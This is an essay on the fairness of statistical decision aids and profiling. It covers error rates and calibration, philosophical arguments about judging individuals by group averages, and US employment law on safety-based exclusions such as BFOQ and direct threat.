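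Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that error rates can differ in a perfectly fair system even when base rates are equal. In his example, each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. A program predicts heads if the labelled chance is above 50%. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have 60% coins and ten have 40% coins. On average, half the coins in each room land heads, but the program wrongly predicts heads for 30% of the people in room A whose coins land tails, and for 40% of those in room B. The rates differ because the coins in room B are harder to predict, not because anyone was treated worse for being in that room.

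Some critics of Hedden accept, in a reply they summarise for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness in every system, but they maintain that the coin argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use. Hedden acknowledges one important difference: a room does not affect anyone's coin, whereas race can affect the arrests, schooling and jobs that go into a risk score.

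Hellman argues from this difference that error rates are worth examining. She compares the ratio of false positives to misses in each group and treats a large disparity as a warning of unfairness, not proof of it. The data may be biased, as arrest records can be, or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. For example, if victims of child abuse reoffend more often, a parole board that counts past abuse against prisoners makes them suffer for it again. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, even after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

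The gap also matters because it affects how long harmless people spend in jail. If every flag in the earlier example led to 30 days in jail, harmless people would spend an average of 2.7 days there in one group and six in the other, even if the court applied the same threshold to everyone.

Calibration is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores could be calibrated by race while it denied loans to reliable minority applicants in high-risk areas. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises another problem, which is that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose a tool assigns each of 100 women a 20% risk of crashing, and 20 of them crash. If 16 of the 20 are among the 50 beginners, the real rates are 32% for beginners and 8% for experienced women,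 so the score is wrong for both groups.

Long and Hedden seem right that equal false-positive rates are a bad target, and Hellman seems right that a large gap calls for an investigation. The most useful response is usually to make the tool more accurate. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) consider scores that are calibrated across the whole population. They prove that miscalibration within groups and unequal scores for people with the same outcome add up, with suitable weights, to the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the outcome is distributed between the groups. If accuracy stays the same, a designer can reduce one kind of unfairness only by increasing the other, but a more accurate tool has less of the two combined. Opposite errors can cancel out in this total, so a low total does not prove that a tool is fair.

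### Whether a grave harm justifies acting on any suspicion

The risk of a very grave harm, such as a murder or a bombing, is a good argument for precautions that apply to everyone, like metal detectors, but a poor one for singling out a few people on weak evidence. The threshold rule does require less risk to justify acting when the harm is worse. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. But in the housing example, even the tenants whom the tool cleared have a risk of at least 0.2%, so the association would have to act against every tenant and would not need the tool. Hellman makes a similar point about airport screening, where enough fear of missing a terrorist would lead the designers to select every passenger.

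The harm also counts only to the extent that the action would prevent it. Evicting a violent tenant may just move the violence to another building. If eviction prevents only half the expected harm, the 25% threshold doubles to 50%.

Finally, some actions may need strong evidence no matter how serious the possible harm. Long notes that detaining someone needlessly arguably violates their rights as well as harming them, and that philosophers have not settled how to weigh a risk of violating rights against a risk of harm. Courts require at least as much evidence to convict someone of murder as of shoplifting, even though a murderer who goes free may do far more damage. American disability law, covered later, likewise considers both the likelihood and the severity of a harm.

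### Graded responses

Since each action has its own threshold, a decision-maker with too little evidence for a severe action can often take a milder one and learn more. Suppose the housing association sends an officer to talk to each flagged tenant. The officer is as accurate as the tool, recognising 80% of dangerous tenants and clearing 90% of harmless ones, and the officer's mistakes are independent of the tool's. In the first group, the officer confirms the flag for 64 dangerous tenants and 99 harmless ones, so a tenant flagged twice has a 39% chance of being dangerous. The chance falls to 1.8% for a tenant whom the officer clears. The figures in the second group are 57% and 3.5%. In both groups, a second flag raises the risk above the 25% threshold for eviction, and a clearance lowers it below the 4.8% threshold for even a phone call.

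Even so, 99 of the 163 people with two flags in the first group are harmless. Anyone who finds evicting them unacceptable probably thinks that a wrongful eviction is more than a third as bad as a missed harm, and should raise the threshold or look for a milder way to protect the neighbours.

The second check helps this much only if it uses new evidence. An officer who rereads the arrest record that triggered the flag will tend to repeat the tool's mistakes. The easiest new evidence to get often comes from the person concerned, but automated systems can make it hard for them to provide it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* includes the case of an assessor who recorded that someone applying for a state-funded carer had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee and the form had no place to say so. In Mikhail Arroyo's case, a request for details before the refusal might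 have revealed that the "Record(s) Found" was one pending shoplifting charge.

Milder responses still burden the people they target, and whoever is deciding should take that into account. Amnesty International reports that people whom governments flag for extra scrutiny can suffer severe distress, and that delayed or denied benefits can leave them deep in debt. An investigation that stops someone's income for three months is a heavy burden. Small burdens also add up when they repeatedly fall on the same harmless person, such as a traveller whom airport staff search on every trip.

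Waiting for more evidence can also cause harm, especially when the danger is immediate. A haulage firm can give an applicant it is unsure about another road test next week, but a dispatcher whose caller hears someone breaking down the door should send a police car and ask the remaining questions while it is on its way.

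## Deciding whether a true generalisation may count against a person

With a threshold of 10%, the housing association would act against flagged tenants in the higher-risk group, whose chance of being dangerous is 14%, and leave flagged tenants in the other group alone. Suppose its figures are right and nobody there dislikes either group. A harmless tenant in the higher-risk group can still complain that the association acted against her but not against a neighbour in the other group who got the same flag. American courts have sometimes refused to let a true average count against an individual, as the section on prices explains. Philosophers disagree about whether the association wrongs her and, if it does, how.

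### The case for using accurate averages

Her complaint can't simply be that she was judged by a generalisation. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgement of people relies on generalisations. An employer who favours good references assumes that people who have them usually work well, and a court that believes an eyewitness is relying on how often eyewitnesses are right. Her complaint also can't be only that she didn't choose her group. Mogensen, in *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, points out that most people accept a minimum voting age and many don't mind insurers charging young men more, although nobody chooses their age or sex.

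Risse and Zeckhauser, in *Racial Profiling* (2004), defend generalisation in the most disputed case, where police consider race in deciding whom to stop or search. They assume that members of some racial groups commit certain crimes more often, and that stopping members of those groups more often prevents more crime than other measures that cost and disrupt as much. If either assumption is false, they see no case for profiling. They also condemn abusive policing and any searching of minorities beyond what helps to reduce crime.

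In one of Risse and Zeckhauser's examples, 10% of a group is doing something illegal, compared with 5% of the whole population. Police who search only that group will catch twice as many offenders per search. Risse and Zeckhauser would not limit searches to the group, because everyone outside it would then know that they could offend freely.

Randall Kennedy, another legal scholar, had objected that such calculations leave out the resentment, hurt and distrust of the police that profiling causes. Risse and Zeckhauser agree that these harms count, but argue that they come mostly from racism elsewhere in society, which profiling brings to the surface. They call such harms *expressive*. For example, a Black customer who waits forty-five minutes for store credit may suspect racism where a white customer sees only incompetence, and the wait hurts her more because of how other people have treated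 her. They conjecture that if police stopped profiling and nothing else changed, Black Americans would be only slightly better off, and they count only that slight difference against profiling.

Risse and Zeckhauser admit that they have no conclusive evidence for this, and Mogensen finds it implausible. One of their readers raised a good counterexample. Before the attacks of September 2001, prejudice against Arabs in America was fairly muted, and profiling may have turned it into open stigma. Risse and Zeckhauser answer that the attacks were too unusual for a fair comparison. Still, the example suggests that profiling can do a good deal of harm of its own.

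Even if they are right about the police, their argument does not easily extend to landlords and employers. They themselves say policing is special because everyone shares the benefit of security and officers must often choose quickly or from a large crowd. In most other areas, whoever is deciding can find out much more about the person.

Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, doubts that preventing harm is enough to justify profiling, even without a history of racism. Williams imagines a society in which platinum blondes have a higher rate of a serious sexually transmitted disease, and argues that doctors would not be justified in profiling them. But much depends on what the doctors do, since offering blondes a free test seems harmless and barring them from marriage until they take one does not.

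### Treating people as individuals

A common objection to profiling goes like this:

1. Decision-makers owe it to people to treat them as individuals.
2. Someone who judges a person by a group average does not treat that person as an individual.
3. So judging a person by a group average wrongs them, even if the average is accurate.

If Schauer is right, this argument also condemns reference checks and driving tests. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, avoids that result by basing the requirement on autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own lives. A decision-maker may generalise, but must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how this person has used that capacity, and must not assume the person is unable to choose differently from the rest of the group. A haulage firm that ignores a 25-year-old man's spotless driving record because "young men are reckless"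 fails both conditions. The firm may meet them if it considers his age alongside his record.

Eidelson's requirement is less helpful when the risk has nothing to do with choice. Nørregaard (2025), in *Accurate, Efficient, and Immoral?*, gives the example of Jasmin, an outstanding PhD applicant with a degenerative disease. The graduate school carefully assesses her skills and qualifications, but rejects her because it estimates that her disease will make her more expensive than other students. Nørregaard argues that Jasmin should not have to prove she can overcome her disease by working twice as hard as everyone else.

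On Nørregaard's account, the graduate school wrongs Jasmin by treating her as an object. It reduces her to one bodily trait, uses that trait as a tool for its own purposes, and disregards the interest that led her to apply. This account covers many other decisions, such as an airline's refusal to hire a blind pilot, which also reduces the applicant to a bodily trait for the sake of other people. Nørregaard allows for this by calling such treatment a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning one that strong enough reasons can outweigh. The airline has such a reason and the school probably doesn't, but showing why takes a further argument.

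### The message that profiling sends

In 2002, police hunting a sniper around Washington, D.C., expected him to be white. Mogensen notes that few people saw any serious injustice in this, although many of them object when police treat Black drivers as likelier criminals. Deborah Hellman, whose work on error rates the last section discussed, has an argument that can explain the difference:

1. It is wrong to demean people, that is, to treat them as having lower moral worth.
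2. Whether an action demeans someone depends on what it means in that society, whatever the person acting intends.
3. Because of the history and culture of race in the United States, a policy of stopping people partly for being Black demeans them.
4. So the policy is wrong, even if the statistics behind it are accurate.

Hellman's argument also explains why charging young men more for car insurance causes so little offence. Young men crash more often, but few people think less of them as human beings for it.

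However, profiling can send a message only if people know about it. As Mogensen points out, many people would still object to racial profiling if the police kept it secret, and the details of profiles often are secret. American airports in the 1990s screened passengers with a computerised profile, most of which the authorities never published, though they insisted that race played no part in it. In *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, Sahlgren (2020) applies a disrespect-based theory to algorithms and accepts the awkward result that secret profiling may, in limited cases, be morally neutral. But secret profiling can still harm people, as when a tenant loses a flat because her ethnicity lowered her score and never learns the reason.

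### Who pays for safety

Her loss points to an argument about how a society shares out the cost of safety:

1. Even in a higher-risk group, most people are usually harmless.
2. Profiling makes these people bear much of the cost of a safety that everyone enjoys.
3. Some of these groups already carry unjust burdens, which may partly explain why their risk is higher.
4. It is unfair to burden such a group further for the benefit of everyone else.

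In Risse and Zeckhauser's example, 90 of every 100 people searched are innocent, and all 90 belong to the same group.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has asked who is entitled to justify profiling to these 90 people. Suppose a white majority has kept Black citizens out of good schools and jobs, and their crime rate is higher as a result. A member of the majority then tells an innocent Black driver that the police must search him because his group commits more crime. The claim about crime may be true, but the majority helped make it true and could help change that. Lippert-Rasmussen draws on G. A. Cohen's example of a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that paying the ransom is the only way to get this child back, and that the parents should therefore pay. The kidnapper is in no position to give the parents this advice, even though someone else could.

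Mogensen argues that the burdens also add up. On this view, using statistics about a trait people did not choose is a small unfairness that good reasons can easily outweigh, but it becomes a serious injustice when it is part of a pattern of similar actions that together do great damage. Marilyn Frye compared oppression to a birdcage, whose wires trap the bird only in combination.

This objection is much weaker for young drivers. They are not an oppressed group, and most will grow older and benefit from the same generalisation. It may also be weaker where the profiled group suffers most from the crime that profiling prevents. Risse and Zeckhauser endorse, with qualifications, the argument that profiling may be in the interest of Black Americans. Because the objection is about who bears the burden, other people can partly answer it by sharing it.

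### Statistics and blame

Many decision aids predict what someone may do, but people also use statistics to decide what someone has already done. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, discusses an accident caused by a cab that nobody can identify. Red Cab operates 60% of the cabs in town, so there is a 60% chance that the cab was one of theirs. That is above the roughly 50% that civil courts require, yet it seems wrong to make the company pay. Thomson's argument is roughly this:

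1. A court should hold someone responsible only on evidence that makes a correct verdict more than luck.
2. To do that, the evidence must have a suitable causal connection to the event.
3. Red Cab's market share has no such connection, because it would be the same whichever cab had caused the accident.
4. So the court should not hold Red Cab responsible on its market share alone.

Schauer points out that a court also relies on a generalisation when it believes a witness who says the cab was red and is right 60% of the time, and the odds may be no better. But the witness's report depends on what happened, since the witness would probably have said green if the cab had been green. Relying on market share would also have the odd effect that, over 100 such accidents, Red Cab would pay for all of them, including the 40 or so that its competitors caused.

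Thomson's argument is compatible with using averages for prediction. A clinic that offers older people a vaccine first is not accusing them of anything. The argument applies when someone treats a prediction as an accusation. The housing association may send an officer to talk to a tenant because his risk is higher than average, but it needs evidence that he threatened a neighbour before it writes to him about doing so.

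### Whether the stakes change what one may believe

In 1994 the legal scholar Jody Armour described a person who shoots a Black stranger, wrongly taking him for an attacker, and claims self-defence on the ground that crime statistics made the fear rational. Armour called this person an "intelligent Bayesian", after the standard method of updating a probability with new evidence. He argued that even a rational belief can be an unreasonable basis for shooting someone, because what is reasonable also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

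The Bayesian's own method gives race less weight than this defence suggests. Suppose that, among strangers who approach someone at night, 1 in 10,000 from one group and 3 in 10,000 from another intend to rob that person. The table shows how the chance of robbery changes with the stranger's behaviour.

| How much more common the behaviour is among robbers | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
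| 2 times (a hand in a pocket) | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 5,000 times (suspicious but unclear) | 33% | 60% |
| 100,000 times (a knife and a demand for money) | 91% | 97% |

The group could reasonably affect the response only in the middle row. Guey and colleagues found a similar pattern in emergency calls. When the situation is ambiguous, the Bayesian can often step back or shout a warning, then see what the stranger does.

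Some philosophers think that the Bayesian may go wrong before shooting, by believing that the stranger is a robber. On this view, called *moral encroachment*, a belief about a person needs more evidence when a mistake would do that person more moral harm. This resembles the threshold rule, but applies to beliefs as well as actions.

A standard example comes from 1995, when the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member. A woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Philosophers usually suppose that nearly all the other Black men there were staff, which would make her guess statistically a good one. Rima Basu argues that a belief like hers can wrong a person even if the believer never acts on it. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger focuses on the harm mistakes cause. Someone who takes a stereotype for granted exposes the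 other person to that harm, and members of stereotyped groups face it again and again. Sarah Moss holds that one should keep in mind that this person may be an exception, and that someone who does so can't know from statistics alone that Franklin is an attendant, or even that he probably is.

Georgi Gardiner (2018) replies that ordinary standards of evidence are enough. If the woman knew only that most Black men at the club were staff, she went beyond her evidence in concluding that Franklin was. Gardiner holds that if a belief does fit the evidence, moral considerations cannot make it less justified, and any fault must lie elsewhere, such as in what the believer pays attention to or does next.

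Gardiner's position seems the better guide for designing a decision aid. If a designer lowered the scores of people whom a mistake would hurt most, the scores would no longer be calibrated, and a user could not tell how much of a low score reflected evidence and how much reflected caution. It is clearer to report the risk accurately and require a higher risk before acting. Bolinger's and Moss's warnings are still useful for the person who reads the score. A manager who sees "high risk" beside the name of a tenant with a 14% chance of being dangerous may start treating him as dangerous, although he is probably harmless.

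### Whether the objections apply to a machine

A decision aid doesn't fear or dislike anyone, and it can take hundreds of facts about a person into account. Hinsch (2022) argues in *Differences That Make a Difference* that it may therefore protect procedural fairness better than human judgement. People profile one another all the time, and Hinsch thinks explicit programming is at least easier to monitor than intuition. That is truer of written rules than of systems that learn from data, which even their designers can find hard to interpret.

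In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) also criticises the usual practice of hiding traits such as sex from the algorithm. An employer who rejects a woman because women more often leave their careers early is using too little information about her. If the system also knows her age, education and work record, Hinsch sees no obvious reason to exclude sex in every case. Hinsch holds that a procedure does not discriminate if its predictions are equally reliable for every group, but that justice also requires proportionate burdens on individuals and a fair overall distribution of benefits and burdens.

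Equal reliability is not a very demanding test. The bank described earlier could pass it while scoring people only by neighbourhood and ignoring their incomes. Using more information to make finer distinctions does weaken the individuality objection, as Davies and Douglas (2020) agree in *Learning to Discriminate*, a study of tools that predict reoffending. But they also warn that a system with enough data can learn a perfect proxy for race, a combination of other variables so informative about race that adding race itself would not change anyone's risk classification. On some accounts of why discrimination is wrong, using such a proxy could be as bad as using race openly.

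A machine's lack of attitudes does little to answer the other objections. Hellman's argument is about what an action means in society, which does not depend on anyone's intention. In *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, Thomsen compares an employer who gives a hiring tool data on sex to avoid hiring women with one who includes the data without realising its effect, and a woman's application fares the same in both cases. In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen argues that algorithms that disadvantage a group indirectly are bad because of the harm they do, and that the same classification can do more harm to people who are already vulnerable.

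Unfair burdens may even grow when many organisations use the same software. Hinsch observes that a woman rejected by one prejudiced employer can find a job elsewhere, but not if nearly every employer rejects her. If most haulage firms buy the same hiring tool, an applicant it misjudges will have the same trouble at each of them. Thomson's objection also still applies, because a hundred variables about what someone is like may predict very well whether he will steal without being evidence that he committed a particular theft.

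None of this makes human judgement better by default. Thomsen argues that even when a system wrongfully discriminates, whether that is a reason to stop using it depends on what would happen otherwise.

### What the public accepts

In a 2004 Gallup poll that Mogensen cites, 72% of Americans considered racial profiling unjustified for catching shoplifters and 67% for stopping motorists, but only 53% for airport security, where the feared harm was worst.

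Nørregaard ran two experiments to find out what makes people accept discrimination in hiring, with 2,055 participants in Denmark and 1,939 in the United States. Participants read about a public-sector manager who rejected all applicants from an immigrant background or, in the American version, all Hispanic applicants. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the manager disliked the group, while others read that the aim was efficiency. The story also varied whether the group really differed from the general population in its likelihood of taking bribes. Participants rated the decision from 1, completely unacceptable, to 7, completely acceptable, and Nørregaard counted neutral answers as acceptance.

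Most participants in both countries opposed the decision, but accurate statistics made it more acceptable. In Denmark, about a third more people accepted it when the manager sought efficiency and had accurate figures than when the manager disliked the group, and about a quarter more than when the manager sought efficiency but had inaccurate figures. In the United States, learning that the difference was real raised acceptance by 111% when the manager's motive was efficiency and by 165% when it was dislike. Even so, about a third of Danes and a fifth of Americans accepted discrimination supported by accurate statistics.

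The statistics made the decision more acceptable even when the manager disliked the group. In their written reasons, Danish participants who accepted the decision put more emphasis on loyalty and protecting the workplace, while opponents wrote about racism and the need to assess each applicant. Aarhus University's *When Do People View Discrimination as Morally Acceptable?* summarises the published study and warns that people can misuse accurate statistics to win acceptance for discrimination. The same could happen when a vendor advertises a tool's accuracy and customers take that as proof that the tool is fair.

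Other surveys suggest that people consider more than accuracy. Aarhus University also describes an experiment on discrimination against women at work, in which 1,019 participants from across the political spectrum responded to whether the act expressed disrespect. Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026) suggest in *Discrimination Preferences* that some people may have moral reasons to favour statistical discrimination, because it rewards groups with higher average merit.

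People's criticism of a judgement is also a poor guide to whether they would make it. In the experiments in *People make the same Bayesian judgment they criticize in others*, participants criticised and even paid to punish someone who judged two people differently because of their groups, although the two had behaved identically. But the participants made the same unequal judgement themselves.

### What the rival views agree on

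The rival views largely agree that a haulage firm should rely on what applicants have done before it considers what group they belong to. For Eidelson, a speeding conviction shows how a driver has used his freedom to choose. On Hellman's account, judging him by that conviction demeans him much less than judging him by his race. Risse and Zeckhauser, who defend profiling, say that using race alone would be absurd because other factors almost always help. Records of conduct can still reflect biased policing. For someone like Jasmin, conduct is not the issue, so the graduate school should ask what she can do with suitable support.

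The firm should also get better evidence when it can. Hinsch holds that estimates based on too little information are somewhat unfair as well as unreliable. Risse and Zeckhauser's defence covers police who have little time or too many people to check, so it does not extend to a firm that has time for a road test.

When better evidence is not available, other people can share the burden. In the example with offending rates of 10% and 5%, police who search only the higher-risk group need about 100 searches to catch ten offenders. If they chose people at random from the whole population, they would need about 200. If the group makes up a fifth of the population, its members would face about 40 of those 200 searches, instead of all 100. Schauer, who defends generalisation in many other cases, thought that longer queues for every traveller might be justified to keep ethnicity out of airport screening.

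Where sharing the burden is impractical, the organisation can compensate the people who bear it. An airport can pay for a flight that an innocent traveller misses because of a search, and a housing association that moves a tenant out while it investigates can pay for temporary housing. Even a strict utilitarian has reason to support this, because it should reduce the resentment that Risse and Zeckhauser count as a harm of profiling.

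## Applying the legal tests for exclusion on safety grounds

A haulage firm that excludes people on safety grounds may have to defend that choice in court. In the United States, the defence depends on the trait involved. If the firm excludes people by sex, religion, national origin or age, it must show a *bona fide occupational qualification* (BFOQ), meaning that the job itself requires the exclusion. If it turns away someone with a disability because they seem dangerous, it usually has to show a *direct threat*, a significant risk of harm that reasonable accommodation cannot remove. The firm must show that this particular person poses the threat, whereas a BFOQ can justify excluding a whole group.

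### Which traits the exception covers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from rejecting applicants because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An exception lets employers hire by religion, sex or national origin if the trait is a BFOQ and the business could not reasonably run as normal without requiring it. In *Kern v. Dynalectron* (1983), a federal court in Texas allowed a company to hire only Muslims as helicopter pilots. The pilots had to fly over crowds of pilgrims near Mecca, and non-Muslims faced the death penalty for entering the city.

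The exception does not cover race or colour. Even if a firm had accurate figures showing that drivers of one race crash twice as often, it could not use them to reject any applicant, however many crashes it expected to prevent.

The same statute also limits how a firm can use software. An applicant needs to show only that sex or race was a motivating factor in the decision, so a firm whose hiring aid adds risk points for being male may be liable even if the applicant's driving record counted for more. The statute also bars employers from adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different cut-off scores, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In hiring, this seems to rule out giving groups different thresholds to equalise their false-positive rates.

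The exception is a complete defence to a discrimination claim. Perkins (2025), a law review article, explains that courts have kept it narrow because a broad version would cancel the prohibition on discrimination.

### The test for safety rules

The leading case on safety concerns age discrimination. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 has an exception worded almost the same as Title VII's, and Western Air Lines relied on it to make flight engineers retire at 60. A flight engineer sat in the cockpit with the two pilots, monitored an instrument panel, and took the controls only if both pilots were incapacitated. Federal rules at the time barred anyone 60 or older from piloting commercial flights but set no age limit for flight engineers. In 1978, two captains who were turning 60, Criswell and Starley, asked to become flight engineers. Western refused, and they sued together with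 a career flight engineer whom the airline had forced to retire.

Western's medical expert testified that disease becomes more likely with age and that nobody could predict who over 60 would have a heart attack, or when. The crew members' experts replied that the decline comes from disease and not from age itself, and that doctors can detect it by examining each person. The jury found for the crew members. In *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict and set out what an employer must prove:

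1. The qualification behind the age limit, such as a low risk of sudden collapse, is reasonably necessary to the essence of the business.
2. The employer has to use age as a proxy for that qualification, because either
   - all or substantially all people over the limit would be unable to do the job safely, or
   - it is impossible or highly impractical to assess them individually.

The requirement about the essence of the business excludes reasons that are only incidental to it. Pan American had hired only women as cabin attendants, partly because passengers found them more pleasant, and an appeals court ruled that this had little to do with flying people safely. Safety is clearly part of the essence of an airline's business. A job qualification may be stricter when the harm it guards against is more likely and more serious. In Western's case, nobody disputed that cockpit crew should be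 healthy.

Showing that the employer needs a proxy is harder. Southern Bell, a telephone company, lost an earlier case over its refusal to hire women as switchmen. It argued that the work was strenuous, but many women could do it. Tamiami Trail Tours, a bus company, successfully defended a rule against hiring drivers over 40. The trial court found that medical examinations could not identify which of these drivers would be unsafe, so the company could exclude them all, although only some were dangerous.

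Western could not make that argument convincingly. Several large airlines employed flight engineers over 60 with no loss of safety. The airline industry assessed pilots individually, and some had returned to flying after treatment for alcoholism or heart disease. The Western official responsible for the retirements admitted that safety had played no significant part in the decision.

The airline wanted the jury to accept any "rational basis in fact" for its rule. The Court refused, because the statute requires such a rule to be reasonably necessary, not just reasonable. Under the Court's ruling, though, an employer has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, does not have to wait for a crash, and may err on the side of safety when the evidence is close.

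The same two alternatives apply to sex, religion and national origin, and the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *10.16 Civil Rights—Title VII—Defense—Bona Fide Occupational Qualification*, includes both. The rule on age from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, also requires an employer who cites public safety to prove that the exclusion makes the public safer and that no acceptable alternative would work as well with less discriminatory effect.

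Suppose a hiring aid reports that 6% of drivers over 60 have a condition that makes them unsafe, compared with 2% of younger drivers. The firm cannot say that substantially all older drivers are unsafe, since 94% of them don't have the condition. It would have to argue that it has no practical way of identifying the 6% who do. If a doctor could identify most of them in an hour, the firm would probably lose, even if the aid's figures were accurate.

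An exclusion that was once lawful can therefore become unlawful as testing improves. The judge in Western's case told the jurors to consider the state of medicine in July 1978, when the airline retired the men. A firm that owns software like the University of Sharjah's, which tracks a driver's gaze in a simulator, will find it harder to claim that it can't assess drivers individually. If it judged drivers by sex instead, it would have to explain why its own measurements were not good enough.

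### Whose safety counts

Danger to other people can justify excluding someone from a job because of sex if it affects how well that person does the job, but danger to the worker herself, or to a child she might have, generally cannot. The Supreme Court made this distinction in a case about prison guards and another about battery makers.

Dianne Rawlinson, a 22-year-old graduate who had studied correctional psychology, applied to be a prison guard in Alabama. The state rejected her because she weighed less than 120 pounds. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the state's height and weight minimums, which applied to both sexes but excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. Alabama said it needed strong guards, but the Court answered that the state could test strength directly.

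Alabama also explicitly barred women from guard posts that involved close contact with inmates in men's maximum-security prisons, which excluded them from about three-quarters of the state's guard jobs. The Court upheld this rule as a BFOQ. Alabama's prisons were so violent and understaffed that another federal court had found them unconstitutional. An estimated 20% of the male prisoners were sex offenders, and they lived among the other inmates in open dormitories.

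The Court accepted that a woman may normally decide for herself whether a job is too dangerous. But it reasoned that the essence of a guard's job was to keep control of the prison, and that if inmates attacked a guard because she was a woman, she could lose that control, which would endanger other guards and inmates.

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, and I think he had the better argument. The record contained only two attacks on women, a clerical worker and a visiting student, and neither attack showed how trained female guards would cope. Other states employed women in such prisons successfully. Marshall also objected that the ruling penalized law-abiding women for what male prisoners might do, in prisons that Alabama had a duty to fix. The majority itself relied heavily on conditions in Alabama, and experts had testified that women could work effectively in a normal maximum-security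 prison. *Dothard* remains the only case in which the Court has approved an exclusion by sex under this exception, and a designer should be wary of treating it as general permission to exclude people on safety grounds.

Johnson Controls made batteries, which exposed its workers to lead. At first, it warned women about the danger to a future pregnancy and let them decide whether to take the risk. Between 1979 and 1983, eight employees became pregnant while their blood lead was above 30 micrograms per decilitre, a level the federal safety agency had identified as critical for workers planning a family. In 1982, the company barred every woman from jobs with lead exposure unless she had medical proof that she could not have children. The people who sued included a woman who had chosen sterilisation to keep her job and a man who had been denied leave to lower his lead level before becoming a father.

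In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the company's policy of barring fertile women from jobs with lead exposure was unlawful. Despite the company's good intentions, the policy openly discriminated by sex, since it let fertile men choose whether to take the risk even though there was evidence that lead could also harm their reproductive systems. The policy could therefore be lawful only if sex was a bona fide occupational qualification (BFOQ). The Court found that it was not, because the women made batteries as efficiently as anyone else and their future children were neither customers nor other people whose safety was essential to making batteries. It left decisions about those children to their parents.

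As OSHA (1991), the federal workplace safety agency, summarised the resulting limit, safety can support a BFOQ only when sex or pregnancy actually interferes with the employee's ability to do the central parts of the job safely. A guard who cannot keep order endangers the people she is there to protect. Lead exposure may harm a child a battery worker has later, but it does not reduce her ability to make batteries.

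So even a real danger can fall outside the exception. A scheduling program that kept women of childbearing age away from lead would break the law as Johnson Controls did, even if its risk estimates were accurate. The company using the program could instead give everyone the facts about lead, offer a transfer to any worker who wanted one, and reduce the exposure.

Justice Byron White agreed that the company should not have won without a trial, but thought that some policies of this kind might qualify, for instance to avoid large damages claims. The majority thought an employer was unlikely to be liable if it warned women fully and was not negligent. The majority also held that the extra cost of employing women could not justify refusing to hire them.

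### Direct threat and disability

Employers decide about people with disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA). They may require that a worker not pose a direct threat to others in the workplace. Under the EEOC's regulation, the possible harm must be substantial, and the employer must consider four factors:

- how long the risk will last;
- the nature and severity of the possible harm;
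- how likely the harm is;
- how soon it might happen.

The employer must assess whether this particular person can now do the essential parts of the job safely. The assessment must rely on a reasonable medical judgement that uses the most current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. Under the EEOC's guidance, a remote or speculative risk isn't enough, but an employer could reject a carpenter who often loses consciousness without warning and would have to use power saws, if no accommodation would reduce the danger. The Fair Housing Act has a similar exception for tenants whose presence would be a direct threat to other people.

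These factors came mostly from *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987), which the Supreme Court decided under an earlier disability law. Gene Arline taught at an elementary school in Florida until the school board dismissed her after her third relapse of tuberculosis in two years. The board argued that it had dismissed her because she was contagious, not because she was disabled. The Court rejected that distinction, reasoning that other people's fear of a disease can disable someone as much as the disease itself. It sent the case back for findings on how the disease spreads, how long Arline would be infectious, how badly it could hurt others, and how likely it was to infect them. The trial court then found that she had posed no real danger to her pupils.

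Decision-makers who sincerely believe that someone is dangerous can still be liable. In *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), a dentist in Maine refused to fill the cavity of a patient with HIV in his office. He offered to do it in a hospital, where she would have had to pay for the use of the facilities. The Supreme Court held that a good-faith belief in a significant risk would not protect him, and that the risk had to be judged on the objective medical evidence available at the time. The views of public health authorities carried special weight, though he could challenge them with credible science. The existence of some risk was not enough, because few activities are free of it. An appeals court later decided that the evidence did not support him.

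A firm that trusts its software is in much the same position as the dentist. A recruiter's honest belief in a "high risk" label is not evidence about the applicant, and neither is a language model's fluent medical explanation for the label. The firm needs to know which facts the label rests on and whether a competent doctor would draw the same conclusion from them.

In *Chevron U.S.A. v. Echazabal* (2002), the Supreme Court extended the defence to cover risks to the worker's own health. Mario Echazabal had worked for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery since 1972. Chevron twice offered to hire him directly, but withdrew each offer after a medical examination found a liver problem, later diagnosed as hepatitis C. Its doctors thought chemicals at the refinery would aggravate the condition. The ADA mentions only threats to other people, but the Court unanimously upheld an EEOC regulation that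 also covers threats to the worker.

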